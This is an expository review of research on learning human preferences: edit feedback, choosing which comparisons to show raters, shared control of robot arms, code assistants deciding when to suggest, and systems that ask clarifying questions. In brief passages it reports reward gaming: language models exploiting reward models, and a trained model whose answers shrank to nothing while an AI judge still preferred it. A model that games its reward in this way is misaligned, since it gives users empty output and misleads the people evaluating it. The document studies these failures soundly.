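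Text researchers use edit distance as a substitute measure of the user's work, but it is a poor one. Turning a summary into bullet points can change hundreds of tokens but take only seconds, especially if the user has another AI system do it. Checking a figure and replacing one wrong digit may take half an hour and change a single token. An assistant that minimizes edit distance would put more weight on the formatting than on the digit.

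The check for unexplained corrections could still be adapted to text edits. If a user rewrites 60 words when deleting 5 would have changed the length and tone just as much, they probably cared about something other than length and tone. But this works only if the user made the smallest edit that achieved what they wanted. Someone who pastes in a new version written by a model has no reason to keep the changes small, and many of the differences will reflect that model's tendencies rather than the user's wishes.

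The absence of a correction is also ambiguous. Gao and colleagues count an unedited draft as having zero cost, and their system then keeps the preference it used for that draft. This is reasonable in their experiment, because the simulated user always edits a draft it judges unsatisfactory. A real user might leave a mediocre draft alone because fixing it is too much trouble, or abandon it and write the text from scratch. The same ambiguity arises with robots when someone doesn't bother to push, but people have a stronger reason to push an arm that is about to spill coffee than to fix a bland paragraph.

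Simulated users make the problem harder to see, because they never get tired. When Gao and colleagues first asked GPT-4 to edit drafts, it changed every one, including those that already matched the preference. They had to add a step in which it first decided whether any edit was necessary. The theory of Misra and colleagues has also been tested only on simulated users. Li, Pan and colleagues found that simulated users gave fully usable feedback on 97% of tasks, and real users on 50%. They counted feedback as fully usable if it was relevant, identified a specific problem and showed how to fix it. The gap was nearly as large when they matched the two sets by type of task, at 97% against 54%.

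## Choosing which comparisons to show people

A person giving a correction decides what to fix, but when people compare options, the system can choose which options they see. Some comparisons teach it almost nothing, because the two options are nearly identical or because it can already predict the answer. In active learning, the system chooses the comparisons it estimates will be most informative. This could save a lot of labour. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) estimate that 100,000 comparisons of summaries took about four years of full-time work, assuming five minutes each. Active learning has helped simulated robots learn faster, but the results for language models conflict.

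### Questions that rule out the most

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues had a robot construct pairs of trajectories for a person to compare. The robot assigns a probability to each combination of reward weights the person might have, then looks for the pair whose answer should remove the most "volume" from that distribution. In simulated driving, this method found the right reward function faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not construct new ones.

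Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, write the value of a question as

value of a pair = min(average of 1 − P(first | w), average of 1 − P(second | w))

P(first | w) is the probability that someone with weights w prefers the first trajectory, and the average is taken over the robot's belief about w. Taking the minimum means the robot plans for whichever answer it would learn less from.

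Suppose the robot is considering 1,000 combinations of weights and people always answer accurately. For one pair of trajectories, the person would choose the first under 900 of the combinations and the second under the other 100. The likelier answer would rule out only 100 combinations, so the pair has a value of 0.1. A pair that splits the combinations 500 to 500 has a value of 0.5, because either answer rules out half. If every question split them evenly, ten questions would cut 1,000 combinations to about one. In practice it takes more questions, because people make mistakes and few pairs split the combinations evenly.

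In the driving task, choosing the best pair one question at a time took 79 seconds per question, so someone answering 150 questions would spend more than three hours waiting. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore choose ten questions at a time. Their best method shortlists 200 promising pairs, then repeatedly finds the two most similar and drops the less informative one until ten are left. This reduced the time to 5.5 seconds per question, but the robot can't use the answer to one question to choose the others in the same batch.

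Ten people then answered 150 questions in each of two simulated tasks. About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving, and about 100 for tossing a ball towards a basket. The method also detected individual differences, including one person who preferred a collision to leaving the road. But nobody answered randomly chosen questions, so the study does not show how many answers were saved by selecting the questions. The evidence for a saving comes from simulations, where random questions did poorly because many were redundant. Choosing one question at a time also did poorly in two of the five simulated tasks, probably because the search for the best pair got stuck on bad pairs.

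These counts are low partly because the robot had little to learn. Each of the two tasks had four hand-written features, whereas a neural reward model has millions of parameters or more.

### Disagreement between reward models

Maintaining a probability distribution over that many parameters is impractical, so Christiano and colleagues used a cruder rule in their 2017 experiments with video clips. They trained an ensemble of reward models, three by default, each on a different random resampling of the answers collected so far. The system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, had each model predict which clip a person would prefer, and showed people the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

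Christiano and colleagues call this a "crude approximation" and say that in some tasks it performed worse than choosing questions at random. They would have preferred to choose questions by the expected value of the information in the answer, but left that to future work. Gleave and Irving read the same experiments as showing a benefit in about three quarters of the tasks.

The idea of asking people about cases where several models disagree predates its use in either field. Gleave and Irving connect it to "query by committee", a machine learning method from 1992. They also cite Sadigh and colleagues, but say that such sophisticated methods are hard to scale. The first rule applied to language models was therefore the one from the 2017 paper, which has roots in general machine learning as well as robotics.

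### Uncertainty that an answer can reduce

The average prediction of several reward models can be uncertain either because each model is uncertain or because the models disagree. Suppose three models estimate the probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B. They predict 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for one pair of answers, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for another. Both average 0.5, but only the second pair is worth asking about, because the models disagree on it.

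For the pair where all three models predict 0.5, the uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning it comes from noise in people's choices. Perhaps the answers are equally good, and people pick more or less at random. All three models predict either choice equally well, so the system learns nothing from the person's choice about which model is right.

For the pair with predictions of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, much of the uncertainty is epistemic, which means that it comes from a lack of data. If the system trusts the three models equally and the person chooses A, Bayes' rule changes their probabilities from 33% each to 7%, 33% and 60%. On average, an answer to this question provides 0.35 bits of information about which model is right, compared with zero for the other pair. (A single choice between two options can provide at most one bit.)

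Choosing the pair with the highest variance in its predictions gives the right result here, since the variance is 0 for the first set and 0.107 for the second. Uncertainty sampling, a simpler rule, selects the pair whose average prediction is closest to 0.5, so it treats the two as equal. The robotics formula has the same weakness when it uses Boltzmann probabilities, because it also depends only on the average prediction. This matters little when people answer reliably, since an average of 0.5 then means that the possible reward functions disagree. It matters more with text, where people often have no clear preference. Lambert's *Preference Data* reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT asked him to choose between two answers with nearly the same content.

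### The failure with summaries

Gleave and Irving tested whether the ensemble rule worked for language, using 92,858 existing human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. At each step, the system drew 16 comparisons at random, chose the one it estimated would be most informative, and received the human answer to that one only. It trained a reward model with 417 million parameters on 4,096 comparisons chosen this way.

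Over five training runs, none of the three rules tested for choosing comparisons did significantly better than random choice. The rules were uncertainty sampling, choosing the comparison with the greatest variance across the ensemble's predictions, and Thompson sampling, which picks one ensemble member at random and follows its predictions.

To find out why, they trained another model on all the human answers and treated its predictions as the truth. They then knew exactly how noisy each answer was and could check whether the ensemble's members disagreed most where its predictions were most wrong. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and rose to at most 0.36 with 42, which explains only about 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, meaning that a predicted 70% came true about 70% of the time. The ensemble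 could therefore be used to estimate total uncertainty, but not how much of it more answers would remove.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too alike. Each started as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new final layer, then trained on a random half of the answers. Pretraining lets a reward model learn from only a few thousand comparisons, but it also gives every copy the same initial biases. The models in the 2017 experiments had no shared pretraining on text.

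Later evidence supports part of this explanation. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, and made five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data, but on new answers, those from different pretraining runs disagreed much more than those from the same run. Two reward models from different runs picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. Even so, reward models from different runs shared some errors, such as overrating long summaries. The study was about how to stop language models from exploiting a reward model, so its results do not show that a more varied ensemble would ask better questions. Pretraining several models also takes far more compute than copying one.

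The failure may have other causes. Gleave and Irving tested only one task, and their system had to choose from existing pairs instead of generating more informative ones. Even after training on the full set of comparisons, their reward model agreed with the human labellers only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so a good choice of 4,096 comparisons could have helped only a little.

### A tenfold saving, and how much of it comes from the questions

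The strongest positive result is in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with fewer than 20,000 comparisons and matched the performance of ordinary RLHF with 200,000. A much larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, simulated the human raters.

They compared four methods, and the differences between them matter more than the headline figure:

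- Offline RLHF collects all the comparisons on answers from the starting model, then trains.
- Periodic RLHF collects 25,600 comparisons at a time, using answers from the latest model, and retrains from the beginning each time.
- Online RLHF updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons, and asks about two answers picked at random from 16.
- Information-directed exploration does the same but asks about the pair, of the 120 possible among those 16 answers, on which an ensemble disagrees most.

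The more than tenfold saving is the difference between the first and last methods, so it combines the benefits of fresh answers and chosen questions. Experiments with Pong agents in 2017 had already shown the value of collecting feedback during training, and that part of the gain needs no estimate of uncertainty. Only the difference between the last two methods isolates the effect of choosing questions. Asghari and colleagues say that online learning and exploration "each offer enormous gains", but they plot this difference as curves and do not say how many comparisons were saved by choosing questions.

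Earlier online training methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to every training signal. This "affirmative nudge" also contributes to the tenfold saving.

Their ensemble addresses the problem of similar members without extra pretraining. It consists of 100 small networks that all read the same internal representation of an answer. Each network includes a part with random weights that training never changes, which keeps the members from all settling on the same predictions where they have little data. Together, the networks add less than 5% to the size of the reward model. If the choice of questions did produce a large gain, a shared pretrained model is less of an obstacle than Gleave and Irving feared. They had suggested that much larger ensembles, or approximations that need less compute, might work.

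One example shows what the ensemble selects when the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." A person's choice between the first two would show at most a preference about style. A much simpler rule that skipped near-duplicates would also have avoided that pair, so some of the benefit may come from avoiding repetition, which was also the problem with random questions in Bıyık and Sadigh's simulations.

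The simulated raters may make the method look better than it would with people. They choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, which is exactly what the reward model assumes, and the same simulator also judged the final models. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold saving at one million comparisons by extrapolating the curve for offline RLHF from 200,000 comparisons to a billion.

### Random choice as a strong competitor

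*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters using online DPO, in which the model generates new answers throughout training. One version of the training used random pairs of answers. The other first selected the prompts on which the model's answers varied most, then the pairs with the largest gap in reward, as implied by the model's own probabilities. AI judges supplied the preferences.

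When GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness, training on random pairs worked better than training on deliberately chosen pairs for all three models. Qwen3-1.7B beat its starting version 85% of the time after training on random pairs, compared with 66% for chosen pairs. The gap was smaller for Llama-3.2-3B (86% against 79%) and Gemma-2B (69% against 65%). With another strong judge, the two methods performed about equally. Choosing pairs deliberately increased the time for each cycle of questions and training from 9 seconds to 181.

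The exception was Gemma-2B with two weaker judges. Some runs with random pairs collapsed, and average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 percentage points, while it hardly changed with chosen pairs. Oh and colleagues conclude that choosing pairs may make fragile training more stable but does not make it more efficient. Average win rates were also higher for chosen pairs in these two cases (76% against 55%, and 97% against 79%), but the results for random pairs varied so much over three runs that the averages mean little.

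Win rates can be misleading. In one run with a weak judge, Gemma-2B's answers got shorter until every answer in a sample of 16 was empty, yet the judge still preferred the trained model more than 70% of the time. Asghari and colleagues report only win rates and a few sample answers, so they could have missed a loss of general ability.

### Why the two results can both be right

Asghari and colleagues measured disagreement about what the rater would prefer, while Oh and colleagues measured how varied the model's answers were. A model can write ten different poems about a goldfish even if the system can predict exactly which one people will like. In a second step, Oh and colleagues picked the pairs with the largest predicted gap, where the system could probably already predict the answer with confidence. Their result is good evidence against this rule but provides little evidence about ensemble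 disagreement. They acknowledge that they tested only one rule.

The two studies also used different baselines. Oh and colleagues compared chosen questions with random ones, using fresh answers for both. Google DeepMind's tenfold saving is relative to training without fresh answers, so the two headline results would be compatible even if the choice of questions contributed nothing to that saving.

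A third difference is how each method uses a pair after a rater has judged it. DPO trains the language model directly on that pair, so the pair has to be both informative about people's preferences and a good example to learn from. Asghari and colleagues have a reward model, so they can use different pairs for these two purposes. They ask raters about the most uncertain pair, but they also train the language model on the answers that the updated reward model ranks highest and lowest, which no rater has to compare.

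Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that this separation matters. They generated answers with 30 different language models, used several rules to choose one pair of answers per prompt, and had a large language model judge each pair. They then used the resulting comparisons to train a reward model and, separately, an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO. The table gives the improvement over the untrained model on a scale from 0 to 1.

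| Which pair the judge compares | Language model trained with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Two random answers | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| The pair with the most uncertain outcome | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers that are both likely to be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A likely best answer and a likely worst one | 0.127 | 0.312 |

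The most uncertain pairs were worse than random ones for DPO but about as good for training a reward model (the difference of 0.019 is just below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant). Pairs with a large gap in quality were much better for DPO, and 5,000 to 10,000 of them worked better than 60,000 random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues explain that a clear difference between a good and a bad answer gives a less noisy training signal than a choice between two strong answers.

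This makes the result from Oh and colleagues more puzzling, because they also looked for large gaps but found no benefit. One likely reason is the source of the answers. A pool of 30 models of very different ability contains some very bad answers, while several answers from one model tend to be of similar quality. Oh and colleagues also used the model in training to measure the gap, with no separate reward model to check it.

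Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue from theory that the most informative pairs are near-ties. Suppose the estimated difference in reward between two answers is 3, with a margin of error of 2. The true difference is then between 1 and 5, so it is already clear which answer is better. For another pair, the estimate is 0.2 with a margin of 0.5, so either answer could be better. A rule that picks the pair with the largest margin of error would choose the first pair. Zhao and Jun's rule subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the margin of error and picks the pair with the highest result. This gives −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so the rule picks the second.

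Zhao and Jun prove that their rule can save many questions. In an example with 100 unrelated pairs, one of them a near-tie with a difference of 0.1, their bound on the number of questions is 200, compared with 10,000 for the usual rule, ignoring constants and logarithms. But they aim to predict the better answer in every pair, even when the difference is too small to matter. The proof also assumes that reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in the robotics work, and that the margins of error are correct. Neural reward models can fall far short of that last condition, as Gleave and Irving's correlation of 0.36 shows. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a better reward model improves the language model trained on it.

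### An experiment to settle the conflict

A decisive experiment would change only the rule for choosing pairs. Researchers would take one language model and one set of prompts, generate 16 fresh answers to each prompt, and update the model after every batch of judgements. Different runs would ask about:

- a random pair
- a random pair after the removal of near-duplicates
- the pair on which an ensemble disagrees most
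- the pair with the largest predicted gap
- the pair that Oh and colleagues' rule selects

The researchers would run each rule once with DPO and once with a separate reward model, and repeat everything with several random seeds, because a single collapsed run can distort an average. People who hadn't supplied any of the training comparisons would judge the final models, and the researchers would also run standard tests of the models' ability. They should also report how well the ensemble's disagreement predicts its errors, as Gleave and Irving did. Without that figure, a failure could mean either that choosing comparisons doesn't help or that the ensemble's disagreement was a poor way to choose them.

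If disagreement helped only with a separate reward model, DPO's double use of each pair would explain most of the conflict. If removing near-duplicates worked just as well, developers wouldn't need the ensemble. If nothing beat random pairs, the saving at Google DeepMind must have come mainly from online training or from raters that fit the reward model's assumptions.

The full version would be very expensive with human raters. Five rules, two training methods and three seeds make 30 runs. At 20,000 comparisons per run and five minutes per comparison, the rating would take 50,000 hours. A cheaper plan would run everything with simulated raters, then repeat only random choice and the best alternative with people. None of the 2026 studies described here reports choosing questions for human raters and training a language model on their answers.

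### What developers do

Published training recipes mostly use fixed rules to choose comparisons. According to Melikidze and colleagues, the open models Zephyr, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 relied on methods that treat every prompt alike, however uncertain the system is about the answers. In UltraFeedback, a common method, a judge scores four random answers and the developers pair the best with one of the other three. For the newer Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, developers paired an answer from a large model with one from a small model of the same family and assumed the large model's answer was better, so they needed no judge. In Melikidze and colleagues' tests, a version of this method gave the best result with DPO, an improvement of 0.137, but the worst reward model, at 0.100.

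Developers who pay people for comparisons try to show them answers from recent versions of the model. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a data company delivers these comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks. Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 such rounds. This resembles periodic RLHF more than a system that chooses each comparison based on people's last few judgments. Closer interaction is difficult because data companies plan their workers' time weeks ahead, and a batch that does not fit the buyer's training software quickly goes out of date. Leading developers publish little about how they collect human preferences, so some may choose pairs by uncertainty without saying so.

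Whether to select comparisons carefully or draw them at random depends on who answers them. When an AI judge gives a preference in seconds, three extra minutes of computing per cycle are hard to justify, and random pairs are a sensible default. Selection is easier to justify when a doctor compares two pieces of medical advice, because a single answer may take longer than three minutes and the doctor's time costs far more than the computing.

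## Shared control and asking the user

A reward model captures what people tend to prefer. During a task, a machine also has to infer what one person wants at that moment and decide how much to do before it is sure. Robotics researchers study this problem as shared autonomy, often with people steering a robot arm by joystick. Steering without help is slow because a joystick usually controls fewer directions of movement than the arm has. But an arm that acts on its own may reach for the wrong object. Similarly, a coding assistant that writes twenty lines after the programmer has typed two may write code the programmer didn't want.

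### Inferring the goal and blending the commands

Suppose a canteen, a block and a cup stand on a table, and the robot assigns each an equal probability of being the person's goal. The person moves the joystick to the left. The robot estimates a 60% chance that someone who wanted the canteen would do this, compared with 30% for the block and 10% for the cup. By Bayes' rule, these figures become the new probabilities of the three goals. After a second move to the left, the probabilities are 78%, 20% and 2%.

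Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, get such estimates by applying the Boltzmann choice model to the person's inputs, with cost in place of negative reward. They count only these inputs as evidence, not the arm's movements. Otherwise, if the robot predicted that the person wanted the canteen and moved the arm towards it, the robot would treat that movement as evidence for its prediction.

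The robot then has to combine its own plan with the person's command. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, showed that several earlier methods were versions of one rule:

robot's movement = (1 − α) × person's command + α × robot's own command

If α is 0 the person has full control, and if it is 1 the robot does. The robot's share rises with its confidence in its prediction. For a study they published in 2012, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Assitive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, used a simple measure:

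confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D)

Here d is the distance to the predicted target, and D is the distance at which confidence reaches zero. Suppose D is 50 centimetres and α equals the confidence. The person steers forward at 10 centimetres per second, while the robot plans to move left at the same speed. At 30 centimetres from the target, the confidence is 0.4, so the arm moves forward at 6 centimetres per second and left at 4. At 10 centimetres, the confidence is 0.8, so the arm moves forward at 2 and left at 8. The measure is crude, since the arm may be close to an object only because the person is reaching past it.

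The study tested that problem with eight students, who used their own arm movements to steer a robot towards the farther of two objects. In half the tasks the robot's plan led to the right object, and in the other half it led to whichever object was nearer, which was the wrong one at first. A "timid" version of the robot gave more help as its confidence rose but never took over completely, while an "aggressive" version took control as soon as its confidence passed a minimum.

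Tasks took about 28 seconds on average. A wrong plan added 30 seconds. Overall, tasks took 19 seconds longer with aggressive help than with timid help, mainly because aggressive help slowed them so much when the plan was wrong. All eight students favoured aggressive help on hard tasks when the plan was right, and they clearly preferred timid help when it was wrong. On easy tasks with a correct plan, opinions were split, and some preferred timid help even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded in 2013 that the robot's share of control should depend on the individual user as well as on the robot's confidence.

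### Helping before the goal is certain

A robot that assists only with its single best guess gives little help while it is unsure, and on a crowded table it may be unsure for most of the task. Javdani and colleagues' robot takes every goal into account. For each movement it could make, it calculates

expected cost = sum over goals of P(goal) × cost of reaching that goal if the robot makes this movement

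Suppose two objects stand ahead of the arm, one to the left and one to the right. Moving straight forward leads to a total cost of 8 whichever object the person wants. Moving towards the left object leads to a total cost of 7 if the person wants that one and 10 if they want the other. When the goals are equally likely, moving forward costs 8 on average and moving left costs 8.5, so the arm moves forward, making progress without knowing the goal. It turns left once the probability that the person wants the left object passes two thirds.

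Javdani and colleagues also add a penalty for departing from the person's command. Finding the exact best action is intractable for the same reason as in assistance games, so they use an approximation called hindsight optimization. The robot chooses its next movement as if it were about to learn the goal for certain, so it needs only the cost of reaching each goal separately, which is quick to compute.

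A robot that expects to learn the person's goal anyway has no reason to seek information about it, so it never asks questions or moves just to see how the person reacts. Javdani and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the person gives input constantly and would probably find questions frustrating. The argument is much weaker for a chatbot, because its user may type one sentence and then wait.

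Ten people with experience in robotics used this newer method and a version of Dragan and Srinivasa's blending to pick up three objects. With the newer method, they finished significantly sooner and used the joysticks significantly less. But they gave blending a higher rating for how much they would like to use it, 4.9 out of 7 compared with 4.1. When they compared the two directly, on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer the newer method), the average was 2.9.

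Neither difference in preference was statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that people liked the faster method less. Javdani and colleagues had expected people to prefer it, but found no support for that. Participants knew they were faster with it, but one said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". People who preferred the faster method tended to let the arm do most of the work and only corrected it, while those who preferred blending often steered against it.

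### How much code to write

A chatbot usually has an α of 1 under the blending rule, because it writes the whole answer and the user gets control back only when it stops. A text assistant can't average two pieces of text the way a robot averages two velocities, since there is no useful midpoint between "return the total" and "report an error", so it can share control only by choosing when to write and when to stop.

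*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) trained a coding assistant to stop where the programmer has a decision to make. The method is based on empowerment, which is how much a person's actions influence what happens later. Someone typing boilerplate code has little empowerment, because what they type is predictable. The assistant should therefore write the predictable part and leave the rest to the programmer.

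To build the training data, Ellis and colleagues cut programs off at random points and used a language model to estimate how likely each continuation was. The assistant then learned to write the longest stretch of the real program for which

probability of the stretch > 2^(−η)

In their simulations η was 0.32, which gives a threshold of 80%. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 95% and 30%. The first three together have a probability of 81%, and adding the fourth lowers it to 24%, so the assistant learns to stop after three. For their study with people, η was 4, which lowers the threshold to 6%, so the assistant would have learned to write all four.

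The unpredictability of a programmer's next token sets an upper limit on its empowerment, which Ellis and colleagues measure by how much information the token gives about the later program. Predictable text therefore always has low empowerment, but unpredictable text can have low empowerment too. For example, whether a programmer calls a variable "total" or "result" is hard to predict and hardly matters, yet the assistant may stop there and wait for the programmer.

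The method required no human ratings. Its training data was 4,138 competition problems with solutions written by a language model, Gemma-3-27B, rather than by people. The same model simulated the programmer in the main tests, where the method raised the rate of solved problems by an average of 192% compared with ordinary training on completions.

The more useful evidence comes from 18 people who worked on a Python problem with two assistants, without knowing which was which. The comparison assistant was an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

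| | Trained to empower | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Of the participants, 78% said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. 61% found its suggestions more relevant, but this result was not statistically significant. People accepted a larger share of its suggestions but fewer in total, about 17 per person compared with 21 for the untrained model, estimated by multiplying the averages. Their preference for the assistant that did less for them fits the comments about control in the joystick studies. However, the trained assistant also interrupted less and made fewer mistakes that people had to delete, which may explain the preference instead.

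### Learning when not to act

The makers of Cursor, a code editor, have used its users' responses to train its completion model to hold back suggestions, because most moments while a developer is typing or moving the cursor are bad times to interrupt. According to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the model handles more than 400 million requests a day, one whenever a developer types a character or moves the cursor.

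Cursor's developers reward the model when users accept a suggestion and penalize it when they reject one. As Plushcap summarizes the method, the aim is to show a suggestion only if it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. Rewards of 0.75 for an acceptance, −0.25 for a rejection and 0 for showing nothing would have this effect. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

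The model should show a suggestion with a 40% chance, which is worth 0.15, but not one with a 10% chance, which is worth −0.15. This rule has the same purpose as the confidence threshold in the joystick study, but here the developers set the threshold through the rewards, and the model learns from users which suggestions pass it.

Cursor reports that the new model makes 21% fewer suggestions and that users accept them at a 28% higher rate, so users accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and see far fewer that they don't want. Releasing a version of the model and collecting the data for the next training step takes one and a half to two hours, which is much closer to a live exchange than the weekly batches of comparisons in ordinary preference training. But the update changes the model for everyone and doesn't help the editor work out what one programmer is trying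 to build at the moment.

Acceptances and rejections are also imperfect evidence. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't accept it within ten seconds. A good suggestion that takes eleven seconds to check is therefore counted as rejected. Acceptances can also make suggestions look better than they are. GitHub Copilot's developers originally optimized for the highest possible acceptance rate, but GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. They now also measure how much of the accepted text stays in the code.

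### An assistant that works alongside the person

Code completion helps by doing what the programmer was about to do. The assistant in *AssistanceZero* has its own character in Minecraft, so it can do something different from the person at the same time. Only the person sees the plan of the house, so the assistant has to infer it from the blocks that the person places and removes. Each correct placement or removal by either of them earns a reward of 1, and each wrong one earns −1.

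The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. They then separated prediction from action. A neural network estimates the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house and predicts the person's next action. The assistant uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves, much as AlphaZero does in chess, and picks the one with the highest expected reward. It therefore takes a range of possible houses into account, as Javdani and colleagues' robot did with possible objects.

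Training also required a simulated person. A model that planned perfectly built much faster than people do, while one that copied 18 recorded sessions by five people was too slow because its small errors added up. Combining copying and planning matched people's speed well. The researchers used this combined model to compare their assistant with two others, one trained to predict what a person would do next and one trained further to imitate an expert human helper.

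| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The assistant in the second row works on nearly the same principle as the one that Ellis and colleagues trained, since it acts only when it is confident about what the person will do next. It was almost useless in Minecraft. The most likely reason is that completing a predictable line of code saves the person typing, whereas in Minecraft the person can place the next block as easily as the assistant can. The person there gets more help from an assistant that digs the foundations or builds the other half of the roof.

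Sixteen people then built a house alone and with three different assistants. They rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The study's design limits how far these results apply to chatbots. The assistant could move, place blocks and break them, but it couldn't ask questions. The researchers also didn't compare it with RLHF, because they thought people would struggle to judge single steps, such as whether moving left was better than moving up.

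They did outline a version for conversation. The user's and assistant's messages would be the actions. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task.

### Rewards that look ahead in a conversation

Two months before that outline appeared, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) published *CollabLLM*, a system with most of the same parts. They argue that RLHF makes assistants passive because it rewards each answer on its own. If a user asks for help with an article, a complete draft looks more helpful than a question about tone, even if the user then spends half an hour correcting it.

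To fix this, they score each reply by the conversations it leads to. For each candidate reply, a language model simulates the user for the next few turns, and the system averages the scores of the resulting conversations. Suppose one candidate is a draft and the other is a question, and each is tested in three simulated conversations. If the conversations score 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3 after the draft, and 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 after the question, the averages are 0.53 and 0.80, so training favours the question. Each conversation's score is its success at the task plus a rating of how engaging it was, minus a penalty for how much the user has to read and write.

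Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in this way and compared it with the original model and with the original instructed to ask questions. With simulated users, the original solved 11.0% of a set of hard mathematics problems, the instructed version 12.5% and the best of the trained versions 16.5%. For code, the figures were 9.3%, 11.0% and 14.0%. The relative gains are considerable, but the models failed at most of the tasks. The instructed version sometimes asked unnecessary questions, which broke up the conversation.

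Interactivity improved the most, rising from 46 to 92 out of 100 for document writing. This result is weaker evidence than the others because a language model scored it and the training had rewarded a very similar quality.

The study with people is more convincing. Wu and colleagues had 201 crowdworkers write documents with an anonymous assistant. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model, and people spent 10.4% less time. The conflict between speed and satisfaction in Javdani and colleagues' study did not appear here. This may be because asking about tone or suggesting an anecdote leaves the decision with the writer, whereas the robot arm moved before the person had decided anything.

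### When a question is better than a guess

Wu and colleagues' model learns to ask because questions tend to lead to better conversations. A second approach gives the machine an explicit test for when to ask. The best-known example is KnowNo, a robotics system that Ren and colleagues presented in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). A language model plans the robot's actions and lists several next steps with a probability for each. The robot discards the steps whose probability is below a cutoff. It acts if one step is left and asks the person to choose if there are more.

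The cutoff comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction. Suppose the designers want the correct step to reach the cutoff at least 90% of the time. They collect 99 example situations in which they know the correct step, note the probability the model gave that step in each, and use the tenth-lowest probability as the cutoff. In a new situation of the same kind, the correct step's probability is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of reaching the cutoff.

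Suppose the cutoff is 0.2, and someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.40, both are above the cutoff, so the robot asks which one to use. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.10, the robot picks up the plastic bowl.

The guarantee requires new situations to resemble the examples, but it holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model needs a lower cutoff, which makes the robot ask more often. The rule also ignores how bad a mistake would be, so the robot would ask which of two identical mugs to fetch as readily as it would ask about the metal bowl. Calculating the value of the answer avoids this, but requires an estimate of how bad each mistake would be.

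Nwankwo, Ellensohn and colleagues (2025), in *SIL*, a paper accepted for a 2026 robotics conference, use a different test. Their robot represents its own understanding of the task and its estimate of the person's understanding as two lists of numbers. It scores their agreement as

alignment = (1 + similarity) / 2 × confidence in the person's understanding × confidence in its own

where similarity ranges from −1 to 1. With a similarity of 0.8 and confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 0.65. If that is below a set threshold, the robot offers some interpretations and lets the person choose, for example after the instruction "go there and return here". The robot completed 90.4% of its tasks. However, both lists are the robot's own estimates, and it starts by copying one from the other with some noise added. If it misunderstands the first instruction, the two can agree and both be wrong.

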